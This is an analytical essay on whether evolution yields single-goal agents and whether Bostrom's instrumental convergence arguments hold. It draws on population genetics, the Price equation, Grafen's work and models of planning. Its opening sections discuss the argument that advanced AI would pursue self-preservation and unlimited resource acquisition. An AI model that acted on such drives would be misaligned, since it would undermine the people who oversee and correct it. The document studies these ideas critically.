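# Does Evolution Produce Globally Goal-Directed Agents, and Do Bostrom's Arguments for Instrumental Convergence Hold?

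## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means. An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts to achieve ends, such as a person, a fox, or perhaps a chess program. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own every stamp in the world both have a use for money, and both need to stay alive. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI use the idea to argue that such systems would seek power, whatever their designers built them to do. They often add a claim about evolution, as a reason to expect agents with the sort of aims the argument depends on.

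The evolutionary claim is that natural selection, over enough generations, should favour organisms whose every action serves one fixed goal, because selection keeps only what reproduces well and effort that doesn't serve that goal is wasted. If this is right about animals, it should also apply to other products of long selection, including trained neural networks.

The convergence claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discusses five such means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

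Together, the claims are that selection produces agents with unified goals and that such agents pursue survival and resources. But either claim could be false while the other is true. If evolution only produces creatures without a unified goal, an engineer might still build a machine with a single goal, and Bostrom's argument would apply to that machine. If evolution does produce single-minded agents, they might still find that acquiring resources uses up more than it gains. Bostrom allows for this in the case of agents that compete with others of similar power or lack technology that takes few resources to use. He reserves his most sweeping prediction, unlimited acquisition, for a superintelligent "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Here that means an AI with no serious rivals.

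Bostrom uses evolution as a contrast with artificial minds, and his argument does not depend on it. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, he says, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and its offspring, or, in a social species, about free-riders and its own reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever, and Bostrom thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human-like values. His "orthogonality thesis" is the general claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so an intelligent agent's ends need not be sensible.

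Refuting the evolutionary claim would therefore remove one reason to expect agents of the kind Bostrom describes, but it would not refute his arguments about how such agents would behave.

### Goals, drives and fitness

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with most of those aims. He uses the example to correct the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had used the term "basic AI drives" in earlier papers on the subject. "Drive" suggests an urge, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one. An agent that neither feared death nor valued being alive would still have a reason to keep itself running if it had work to finish.

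Fitness is an organism's or gene's expected contribution to later generations, relative to its rivals. If a vixen's build and habits would normally let her raise four cubs to breeding age while her neighbours raise two, she is fitter than they are, even if a car hits her in her first spring. She doesn't need to want descendants to be fit. She has proximate drives, which are motives such as hunger that evolved because they tended to raise fitness. In the standard illustration, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, an animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, which helps it survive the winter and have offspring the next summer. The animal doesn't have to work any of this out. Apples taste good, so its brain only has to find a way to get more of them off the tree.

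A goal is instrumental only if the agent pursues it to serve some further goal. If the vixen simply wants food, then food is a final goal for her, even though eating helped her ancestors reproduce. The LessWrong author DragonGod makes the same point about fear, play and friendship in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. These presumably spread because they helped mammals survive and breed, but mammals now seem to value them for their own sake.

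Natural selection is one example of a selection process, meaning any process that keeps some variants and discards others based on their results. Other examples are a baker who tries twelve recipes and keeps the two that sell, and a company that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its score. What a process selects for is a separate question from what its products want, since the baker can select for sales even though bread doesn't want anything.

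In decision theory, an expected utility maximiser is an agent that gives every outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. For example, somebody might rate a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, any walk with an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. If there is a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it is worth 9, so she leaves it at home. An agent is coherent if its preferences and choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe it as an expected utility maximiser. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is not coherent, because no three numbers fit that ranking.

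### One task at a time, or one goal for everything

An agent is goal-directed when it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and changes its actions when the expected effect changes. For example, a traveller who hears about a rail strike and books a coach instead is goal-directed about getting to the coast. Many animals and machines meet this definition, but the evolutionary claim requires much more.

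*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (DragonGod, 2023) distinguishes local optimisation from the more demanding idea of global goal-directedness. In local optimisation, an agent plans or searches to complete a particular task, such as planning a trip, solving a puzzle or finding a good chess move. The task can come from any source, such as habit, hunger or an instruction. Planning is one of several tools the agent uses, and it stops planning once the task is done.

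Global goal-directedness means directing all of one's actions, over one's whole active life, at the same fixed final goal or goals. DragonGod's example is an agent whose goal is to save as many lives as possible. It eats, sleeps, plays or works only when nothing else it could feasibly do at that moment would raise the expected number of lives saved by more. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives a more formal version, in which the agent's decisions are well described as picking whichever action maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The woman with the umbrella made this kind of calculation for one morning, but a global maximiser would use the same utility function for every decision in its life.

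Readers of DragonGod's essay objected that "global" already has a settled meaning in the study of optimisation. There, a local method improves by small steps from its current position and may stop at a solution that is only better than those nearby, while a global method looks for the best solution overall. DragonGod accepted the point and switched to "task-specific" and "total". The two senses of "global" are independent. A globally goal-directed agent can be a bad optimiser that never gets past a local optimum, as long as everything it does is aimed at a single goal. And a program that finds the provably shortest route between two towns has found a global optimum without having any aim beyond the route.

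Wide-ranging reasoning is also different from having one goal. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, quotes an example in which a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a hired car, which gets somebody to the supermarket for milk. A person can follow that whole chain and then turn to something unrelated. Such a person lacks what nostalgebraist calls a "wrapper", an outermost loop with a fixed goal that selects which abilities to use and when. A wrapper doesn't explain the abilities either, because a goal of maximising paperclips doesn't give a machine the ability to win at chess. A machine's skill at chess therefore doesn't show that it has a wrapper. On nostalgebraist's account, humans outdid the other apes without one, and their goals often change. He asks whether natural selection or the training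 of neural networks has ever produced a wrapper, which is roughly the evolutionary claim posed as a question.

### Describing a goal and having one

People who call a system an optimiser might mean that its behaviour reliably pushes the world towards states that score high on some measure, or that something inside it represents the goal, searches through options and evaluates them. DragonGod calls these behavioural and mechanistic optimisation. The bottle cap in Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but no search happens inside it. Filan thinks agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

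The behavioural reading is too easy to satisfy on its own, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a function gives 1 to whatever a rock does at each moment and 0 to anything else it might have done, the rock maximises utility perfectly. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes this point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), where she sets out an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who uses the example of a creature that just twitches. DragonGod tries to exclude such cases with two conditions on the utility function. It must be possible to state it compactly, which rules out a long list of everything the rock does. It must also be non-trivial, which rules out a function that gives every state the same score, since a rock maximises that one too.

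This matters for both claims. Even if a biologist can describe an animal's behaviour as though it maximised fitness, it doesn't follow that the animal has fitness, or any other single thing, as its goal. Bostrom's argument also needs more than a description, since even a rock can be described as maximising some utility function. He expects an intelligent agent to *recognise* that some means would serve its ends, including means nobody had thought of, and then to use them.

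### Measuring goal-directedness

Recent work tries to keep the behavioural approach but make its test less trivial to meet. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. One picks a candidate utility function and models how an agent pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour than random guessing would.

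Their example is a mouse that finds cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model of it does too, and the average log-probability that model gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. Predicting each move by coin toss would give ln 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, whichever direction the mouse favours.

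MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so a rock scores zero for what happens to a distant piece of cheese. But any deterministic system gets the maximum score if it is measured against its own actions, so they think it would be uninformative to score a language model against the text it writes. Another of their theorems implies that behaviour cannot always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. If a mouse can affect whether it gets food only by using a lever, its behaviour is at least as good evidence of a goal about the lever as of a goal about food.

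A low score may also reflect incompetence, as with a keen mouse that has no sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) deals with this by first measuring an agent's capabilities. On its scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is what the agent would achieve by fully using its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best.

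Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of this measures an objective property. Some of their counterexamples seem answerable. One is a cheese-craving stone, for which random and optimal behaviour coincide because it cannot move, and they concede that the zero-influence result may already cover it. Their worry about granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal, is harder to answer. A mouse that approaches cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The problem is worst for claims that a single goal governs a whole life, because almost any life serves a vague enough goal ("do well") and none serves a narrow enough one. Anyone who says that evolution produces agents with one fixed goal therefore has to name the goal before looking at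 the behaviour.

The other approach is to look inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grid mazes with a goal square. In one maze, where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could handle an instrumental goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which a perfectly goal-directed agent would ignore. The model mostly ignored it, but picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

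They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. From these they could recover a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and some of the moves it was about to make. The model's actions broadly fitted that map. This is a kind of evidence for a represented goal that no record of moves could supply, but it doesn't show that the network searches over the map. The researchers had also written the goal into the prompt, so this is local optimisation, however well the model performed.

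## What natural selection maximises and what it does not

Most population geneticists doubt that natural selection maximises reproductive success. People often assume that it does, because selection keeps whatever reproduces best, and infer that organisms have reproductive success as their goal. Even if selection does maximise reproductive success, organisms might not have it as their goal.

Selection happens when individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The more prolific variants then make up a larger share of each new generation. Dark peppered moths, for example, were once very rare in England because birds could easily spot them. When factory soot blackened some cities, light moths became easier to spot, and dark moths spread. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala,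 2023) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If each breeding moth has 300 offspring and 1% of a light moth's offspring survive to breed, a light moth leaves 3 breeding offspring on average. If dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, a dark moth leaves 4. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a general formula for this kind of change. Its selection term is

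Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is an individual's value for some trait. It could be the individual's height, or it could be 1 if the individual is dark and 0 if it is light. The population's average z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Cov is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with higher z tend to leave more offspring.

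With equal numbers of light and dark moths, the average number of offspring is 3.5, so w is 4/3.5 = 1.143 for a dark moth and 3/3.5 = 0.857 for a light one. The average of w × z is half of 1.143, or 0.571. The average of w is 1 and the average of z is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.571 − 0.5 = 0.071. The share of dark moths should therefore rise from 50% to 57.1%, which matches the 4 of every 7 offspring that are dark.

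The full equation also has a term for systematic differences between parents and their offspring, which is zero if offspring simply copy their parents. In a passage reprinted in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Price noted that the formula holds for any kind of mating or number of chromosome sets, and "even for imaginary species with more than two sexes". It is this general because it is an identity. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and so predicts nothing by itself. It also does not identify causes. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a trait can covary with fitness because it raises fitness, because fitness raises it, or because something else raises both.

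The average of w is always 1, because w is measured relative to the average. The covariance therefore shows how the mix of types is changing, but not whether the population as a whole is leaving more or fewer offspring than before.

### How the fitter type can lower average success

Suppose that every plant in a field has one randomly chosen neighbour, and that its seeds grow into plants of its own height. Two short neighbours make 10 seeds each. A tall plant beside a short one takes most of the light and makes 12, while the short one makes 4. Two tall neighbours shade each other and have both spent energy on stems, so they make 7 each. (These numbers are invented.)

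| Share of tall plants | Seeds per tall plant | Seeds per short plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 9.4 | 9.61 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 7 | 8.25 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 7.21 |
| Almost 100% | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Tall plants make more seeds than short ones in every row, so they spread until no short plants are left. As they spread, the average number of seeds per plant keeps falling, from 10 to 7. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that the fitness of a type depends on how common it and its rivals are. Sotala takes a similar case from a textbook, in which fruit bushes evolve trunks, shade out their neighbours, and become a wood of trees that bear less fruit than the bushes did.

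This seems to contradict the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes added together. A variance can't be negative, so it seems that mean fitness can't fall.

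Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains how Price reconciled the theorem with such cases. Price read the theorem as covering only the change that would occur if each gene kept its current average effect on fitness. In the field of plants, when half are tall, the variance in seed output is 1.56. Dividing this by the average of 8.25, as the generation-by-generation version of the theorem requires, gives 0.19. The average would rise by exactly that amount in the next generation, when 57.6% of plants are tall, if tall plants still made 9.5 seeds and short ones 7. But both types now have more tall neighbours and make fewer seeds, so the average falls by 0.22.

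Some biologists treat the rise of 0.19 as selection's contribution and attribute the rest of the change to a worsening environment. Birch rejects this because selection often changes the effects of genes by changing how common those genes are. In the field, the spread of tall plants produced the extra shade. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that selection raises average fitness.

### Grafen's case for the maximising organism

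A field of tall plants is a poor result for the population, but each plant is doing as well as it can given its neighbours. A short plant among them would make 4 seeds instead of 7. Birch therefore separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims that each individual has the best option available to it. Biologists who study behaviour usually mean the claim about individuals, which the field of plants does not contradict.

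In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness as a replacement for counting an individual's own offspring, which is the wrong measure for animals that help their relatives. Inclusive fitness is the number of offspring an individual would have without help or harm from those around it, plus its effects on the number of offspring other animals have, weighted by relatedness. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and c is the number the helper loses. If a bird gives up one chick so that her full sister (r = ½) can raise three more, r × b is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours the help. For a half-sister (r = ¼), r × b is only 0.75, so selection doesn't favour it.

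The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection justifies treating organisms as if they were maximising a quantity of this kind. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* describes Darwin's central argument as the claim that mechanical processes can produce the appearance of design. Population genetics now describes these processes mathematically. To represent the appearance of design, Grafen borrows the "optimisation programme" from economics, which consists of a set of available options and a quantity to maximise. An organism solves the programme if no available option would score higher than the one it has.

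*A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) then connects the two kinds of mathematics. If every individual takes an optimal option, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short of the optimum, there are still no fitness differences, but a better alternative would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in how close they come to the optimum, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness, as in the Price equation. Grafen later extended the proof to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise.

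There is also a practical case for treating organisms as agents that maximise inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, point out that a biologist can predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved. They prefer inclusive fitness to counting offspring because an animal's offspring depend partly on what its neighbours do, which it can't control, whereas inclusive fitness counts the animal's own effects. Gardner (2019) adds that people are much better at logical problems when they are framed in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think of organisms as agents notice patterns they would otherwise miss.

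These are good reasons to use the idea as a tool, but weaker reasons to think it is exactly true, which most of its defenders don't claim. Levin and Grafen accept that it works cleanly only when the effects of social behaviour simply add together. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it isn't clear how much of the surplus to credit to each. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call the idea that selection makes organisms look designed to maximise their fitness an "incredibly useful approximation".

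Wild and West defend inclusive fitness against biologists who think that organisms maximise something else. Fromhage and Jennions had described animals that live in pairs, where one breeds, the other helps, and breeding fails without help. If inclusive fitness leaves out all offspring that depend on help from others, a breeder with two young has an inclusive fitness of 0, while its helper has 2r, where r is relatedness. This wrongly implies that helping a relative always beats breeding. Fromhage and Jennions propose "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back whatever an animal gains or loses through its partners' actions. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's measure leaves out only social effects that differ from the population's average, so it never excluded normal amounts of help. They also argue that crediting an animal with both the help it gives and the help it receives counts some offspring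 twice. Even biologists who agree that organisms look like maximisers therefore disagree about what they maximise, which makes it harder to name a single goal in advance.

### Frequency dependence and genetic constraints

Grafen's 2002 proof assumes that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on what others are doing. Grafen's later work on inclusive fitness allows for social behaviour but still excludes frequency dependence, where a strategy's fitness depends on how common it is. To handle this, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends judging each strategy as a rare newcomer in a population that uses another. A rare tall plant among short ones makes 12 seeds to their 10 and spreads, while a rare short plant among tall ones makes 4 to their 7 and dies out, so being tall is the stable strategy. This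 preserves a form of maximisation, but only relative to what everyone else is doing, and a stable strategy may not exist. In a population structured like rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of another and then loses to a third, and the organisms needn't become better adapted.

Genetic inheritance can also stop the fittest available type from spreading to the whole population. The sickle-cell gene is the standard example. People with one copy resist malaria, people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. Where malaria is common, having one copy is best, but when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children get two copies and a quarter get none. The population can therefore settle into a stable mix in which many people are not of the fittest type.

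Birch uses such cases to show a gap between Grafen's theorems and the conclusion biologists want from them. The sickle-cell mix is stable even though a better type is possible, such as one with a gene that gives resistance without anaemia. A population in which everyone had one copy of the sickle-cell gene would satisfy Grafen's conditions for optimality, since everyone would have the best type, but the next generation would include people with two copies or none. So Grafen's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable population. Grafen has also drawn attention to these cases and accepted that they may call the value of the links into question.

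Selection raises mean fitness even less reliably when several genes interact, because a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it in a new combination. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which mean fitness falls over time, even though no individual's fitness depends on how common any type is.

These obstacles may only cause delays. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, set by genetic details, before a final stop where every individual has its best response to the others. New mutations would eventually remove the obstacles, for instance by supplying the better resistance gene. Birch replies that this depends on whether the right mutations turn up and whether the environment stays the same for long enough, and theory can't establish either. The philosopher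 Samir Okasha reached a similar view in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review, the book concludes that no theoretical argument shows that selection maximises fitness in general, so biologists need to justify the assumption with evidence.

There is such evidence for some traits, and Birch thinks it makes more sense to start from those traits and infer the conditions that produced them. If a trait is close to the best available, its past conditions were probably of the unusual kind that allow selection to produce such a trait. This inference is useful in biology, but it doesn't support a general claim that selection, given enough generations, perfects every trait it acts on.

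### Conflict within one organism

Treating an organism as an agent with a goal also assumes that its parts work towards the same end. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this "unity of purpose". It requires that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to its own fitness, which is not true of every trait. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, for example, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome whose genes disrupt the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. This harms the males, who make far fewer working sperm, but the sperm they do make carry the variant, so it can spread. Most of what such a male does, including courtship, still promotes his reproduction.

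Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. The ant forages as usual by day, but each evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist could not explain the climbing by the ant's own reproductive interests.

Okasha regards these as exceptions. Organisms have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict, such as the fair shuffling of chromosomes into sperm and eggs, and these usually work well enough for the agent idea to be useful. Wilson wonders how strict the condition can be, since conflict between genes is widespread and people with conflicting aims are still agents. If unity is a matter of degree, most organisms have a lot of it. That is enough for Grafen's analogy to hold in most cases, but not enough to support the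 claim that selection makes every action serve a single goal.

### Whether fitness is the target

Sotala questions whether natural selection optimises for fitness. He is responding to a common argument that evolution optimised humans for fitness, and that humans, who use contraception, then stopped pursuing it. Sotala thinks the first step is wrong, and uses the example of a moth breeder to explain why.

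The breeder likes light moths and has 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest breed, along with 36 of those in between and 8 of the darkest. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells to the next generation, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, which is 45 for each original copy. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, which is 32.5 for each. These two ratios measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness. It would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because whatever the breeder selected for would have the higher fitness.

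Sotala argues that the same is true of wild moths, since the arithmetic doesn't change if birds determine which moths breed. On this view, the target of selection in the wild was first light colouring, then dark when the soot came, then light again when the air cleared. In some bacteria, the traits that selection favours change in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. Making the antidote is then wasteful too, and selection removes that as well. The population now has no defence against the toxin, so making it is an advantage again.

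One commenter agreed with most of these facts but objected that the traits are "not drawn from a hat". Wild moths became darker *because* dark moths were surviving and reproducing better. A breeder chooses a colour and arranges for survival to match it, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives, and the population changes colour as a result. Another commenter said that the bushes that turn into trees are consistent with the usual view, because selection still follows fitness locally, though not globally. Each step favours the type currently reproducing better, even if the end result is worse, as it is in the field of plants.

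I think the commenters are right about the causes. If light moths began dying of a new disease, the breeder could keep choosing the light survivors, but nothing in the wild would keep light colouring common. Colours in the wild would still spread when they helped moths reproduce, so selection does seem to track reproduction. But this doesn't restore the argument Sotala was attacking. Selection tracks reproduction by favouring particular traits, such as a colour or a tendency to care for young, and the organism ends up with those traits. The first commenter agreed that humans, to a first approximation, still have the drives they were selected for.

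### From behaviour to goals

Even when the conditions for maximisation hold and an animal behaves exactly as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, it need not have that goal. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha accepts this as a statement of what the behaviour is for, but it doesn't describe what goes on in the bee, whose nervous system is too simple and whose behaviour is too rigid for it to have such a want. The bee is acting on hormonal impulses. Biologists also talk this way about cacti, describing spines as a strategy that a cactus has adopted against the animals that would eat it.

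Even behaviour that looks like planning can have a simpler explanation. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to study the ground carefully before setting off. Okasha cites experiments which found that the spider decides which way to move at each moment by the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its view, rather than by planning a route. This happens to lead it to the prey by the most direct path.

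So even a proof that an animal's behaviour maximises its fitness would leave open what the animal is trying to get, if anything.

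## When selection favours planning over ready-made responses

A *Portia* spider can reach its prey by a long detour without planning the route, so it isn't obvious how planning would benefit a lineage. Planning means comparing possible actions by their expected results before taking one. This takes time and energy, and a bat would probably catch a moth that stopped to compare escape routes. Selection favours planning when an animal's ready-made responses would often be wrong and it has the time and information to find better ones.

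Suppose that a fixed response earns an animal 10 in familiar situations and 0 in novel ones, while planning earns 8 in both. A mixed design uses the fixed response in familiar situations and plans in novel ones, but pays 0.5 every time to tell which is which. (These numbers are invented.) If a share p of situations is novel, the average earnings are:

- Fixed response: 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p
- Constant planning: 8
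- Mixed design: 10(1 − p) + 8p − 0.5 = 9.5 − 2p

| Share of novel situations | Fixed response | Constant planning | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 8 | 9.46 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 8 | 7.7 |

The mixed design does best when p is between 0.0625 and 0.75. That range is wide because telling the situations apart reduces the average payoff only slightly. If it reduced it by more than 1.6, the mixed design would never win, and selection would favour the fixed response when p was below 0.2 and constant planning when it was above. Mistakes also narrow the range. If the animal failed to notice a quarter of novel situations and earned 0 in those, the mixed design would average 9.5 − 4p, and constant planning would do better once p exceeded 0.375.

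Even the simplest use of information has this problem. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model a jellyfish that could swim fast all the time, in case a predator is near, or slow down when it feels no touch. Slowing down saves energy but is dangerous if the jellyfish misses a predator. Say that a predator is near 10% of the time, that swimming fast when there is no predator loses 1 point, and that slowing down when there is one loses 20. Compared with always swimming fast, using a sensor with 35% false alarms and 35% misses saves 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 points on average and loses 0.1 × 20 × 0.35 = 0.7, so the jellyfish would do better to ignore the sensor, even if it used no energy. If the jellyfish responded to fainter touches, the same sensor might give 70% false alarms and only 10% misses. Using it would then save 0.27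 and lose 0.2, a small gain. Turner and colleagues find that animals can start using information with poor sensors only if their threshold for acting makes up for the sensors' errors.

### Inheriting a ranking and learning the rest

The economist Arthur Robson developed the best-known model of why novelty might favour giving an animal preferences instead of fixed behaviour. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner sets the manager's incentives but leaves many decisions to the manager, who knows more about what happens day to day.

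In their model, an animal divides its time between several foods and chooses where to look for each. It produces offspring at the rate

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

Here π₁ is the share of its time the animal spends on food 1, and p₁ is the chance of finding that food at the place it has chosen. The function λ rises with the supply of each food. If the chances stay the same for long enough, selection can settle both where the animal goes and how it divides its time, because lineages that do these things well outgrow the rest. The animal then doesn't need to judge anything for itself. If the chances change too quickly, no inherited habit can keep up, but the animal can still see where the food is this year. It then does best if it inherits λ as a ranking of diets, wants a diet that ranks highly, and works out for itself where to go.

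For example, suppose an animal's rate of having offspring, λ, is the square root of its fish supply times its berry supply, and it spends half its time on each. Fishing succeeds 40% of the time. Berry-picking succeeds 80% of the time on whichever side of the valley has a good crop, and 20% on the other. An animal that always picks berries on the north side has offspring at a rate of √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 in years when the north has the good crop and √(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.14 in other years. An animal that likes a mixed diet and goes wherever the berries are has a rate of 0.28 every year, minus whatever it loses by searching. It would struggle to learn the benefits of a mixed diet from its own experience, so it helps to inherit the taste for one.

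Robson and Robalino's animal can observe the chances, but the one in Robson's (2001) *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* has to learn them. It faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly between options with unknown odds and sees only what it gets. Robson showed that the animal can adapt quickly to any odds if it has a utility function based on its expected offspring. It doesn't need beliefs about probabilities, because a simple rule of thumb that uses this utility function leads to the best result. Conversely, Robson proved that any rule that leads to the best result for all possible odds must implicitly contain this utility function, meaning that an observer could infer it from the animal's choices.

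So the model gives good reason to expect inherited rankings in a changing world, but little reason to expect planners. The successful animal in the bandit problem follows a rule of thumb, and the converse describes its choices but not how its brain makes them. Robson and Robalino do think that brains contain something like a utility function, in the form of neural activity that drives choice, but they base this on evidence from neuroscience.

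Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary work, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different when we take them into account. One such idea is that people and animals rely on "fast and frugal" heuristics. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, give the example of Take The Best, a rule for choosing between two options. The chooser checks one cue after another and decides by the first that separates the options. An animal using this rule might go to the redder of two bushes and consider their size only if the colours matched. It could do this with bushes it had never seen before, without making a forecast or weighing costs.

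Computer simulations let researchers evolve the inherited ranking along with the behaviour. The usual starting point is *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). The survey *Learning and evolution* cites this work for the idea that evolution can produce creatures that generate their own reward signals from what they sense. The creatures learn from these signals during their lives, although they cannot observe in their surroundings how many descendants they will have.

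Learning can also work against evolution. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), simulated agents decided for themselves when to mate, and learning could make them more or less inclined to do so. When the only reward was energy, the agents lost interest in mating. Making mating itself rewarding solved the problem. The agents had been learning to pursue the wrong thing, and a more capable learner might have given up mating even sooner. Robson's model avoids this problem by assuming that the animal inherits the right utility function. Flexibility is only worth having if the inherited ranking of outcomes is reasonably good.

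### What planning adds to trial and error

The agents in that simulation learned by acting and being rewarded, whereas a planner can reject a bad action without trying it. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) builds on an earlier scheme by Daniel Dennett to distinguish several abilities that come between a fixed response and this kind of planning.

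Some animals can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This ability is very widespread, and even a roundworm with 302 neurons has it. Fewer animals seem able to learn from the consequences of their own actions. Researchers have found this in animals such as bees, crabs and some molluscs, but not in worms, although Godfrey-Smith warns that a missing report is weak evidence that an animal can't do something. The most demanding ability is to test an action "offline", by working out what would happen without doing it. People can do this. Godfrey-Smith thinks it isn't clear that any other animal can, though some mammals and birds might.

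Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it can learn what predicts what, it may look for fruit the next time it feels the wind. If it can learn by trial and error, it may start shaking branches after it happens to shake one and gets fruit. An animal that understands causes could go straight from watching the wind to shaking the branch. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on a puzzle box that allowed a similar shortcut. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but missed the shortcut, while two-year-old children found it.

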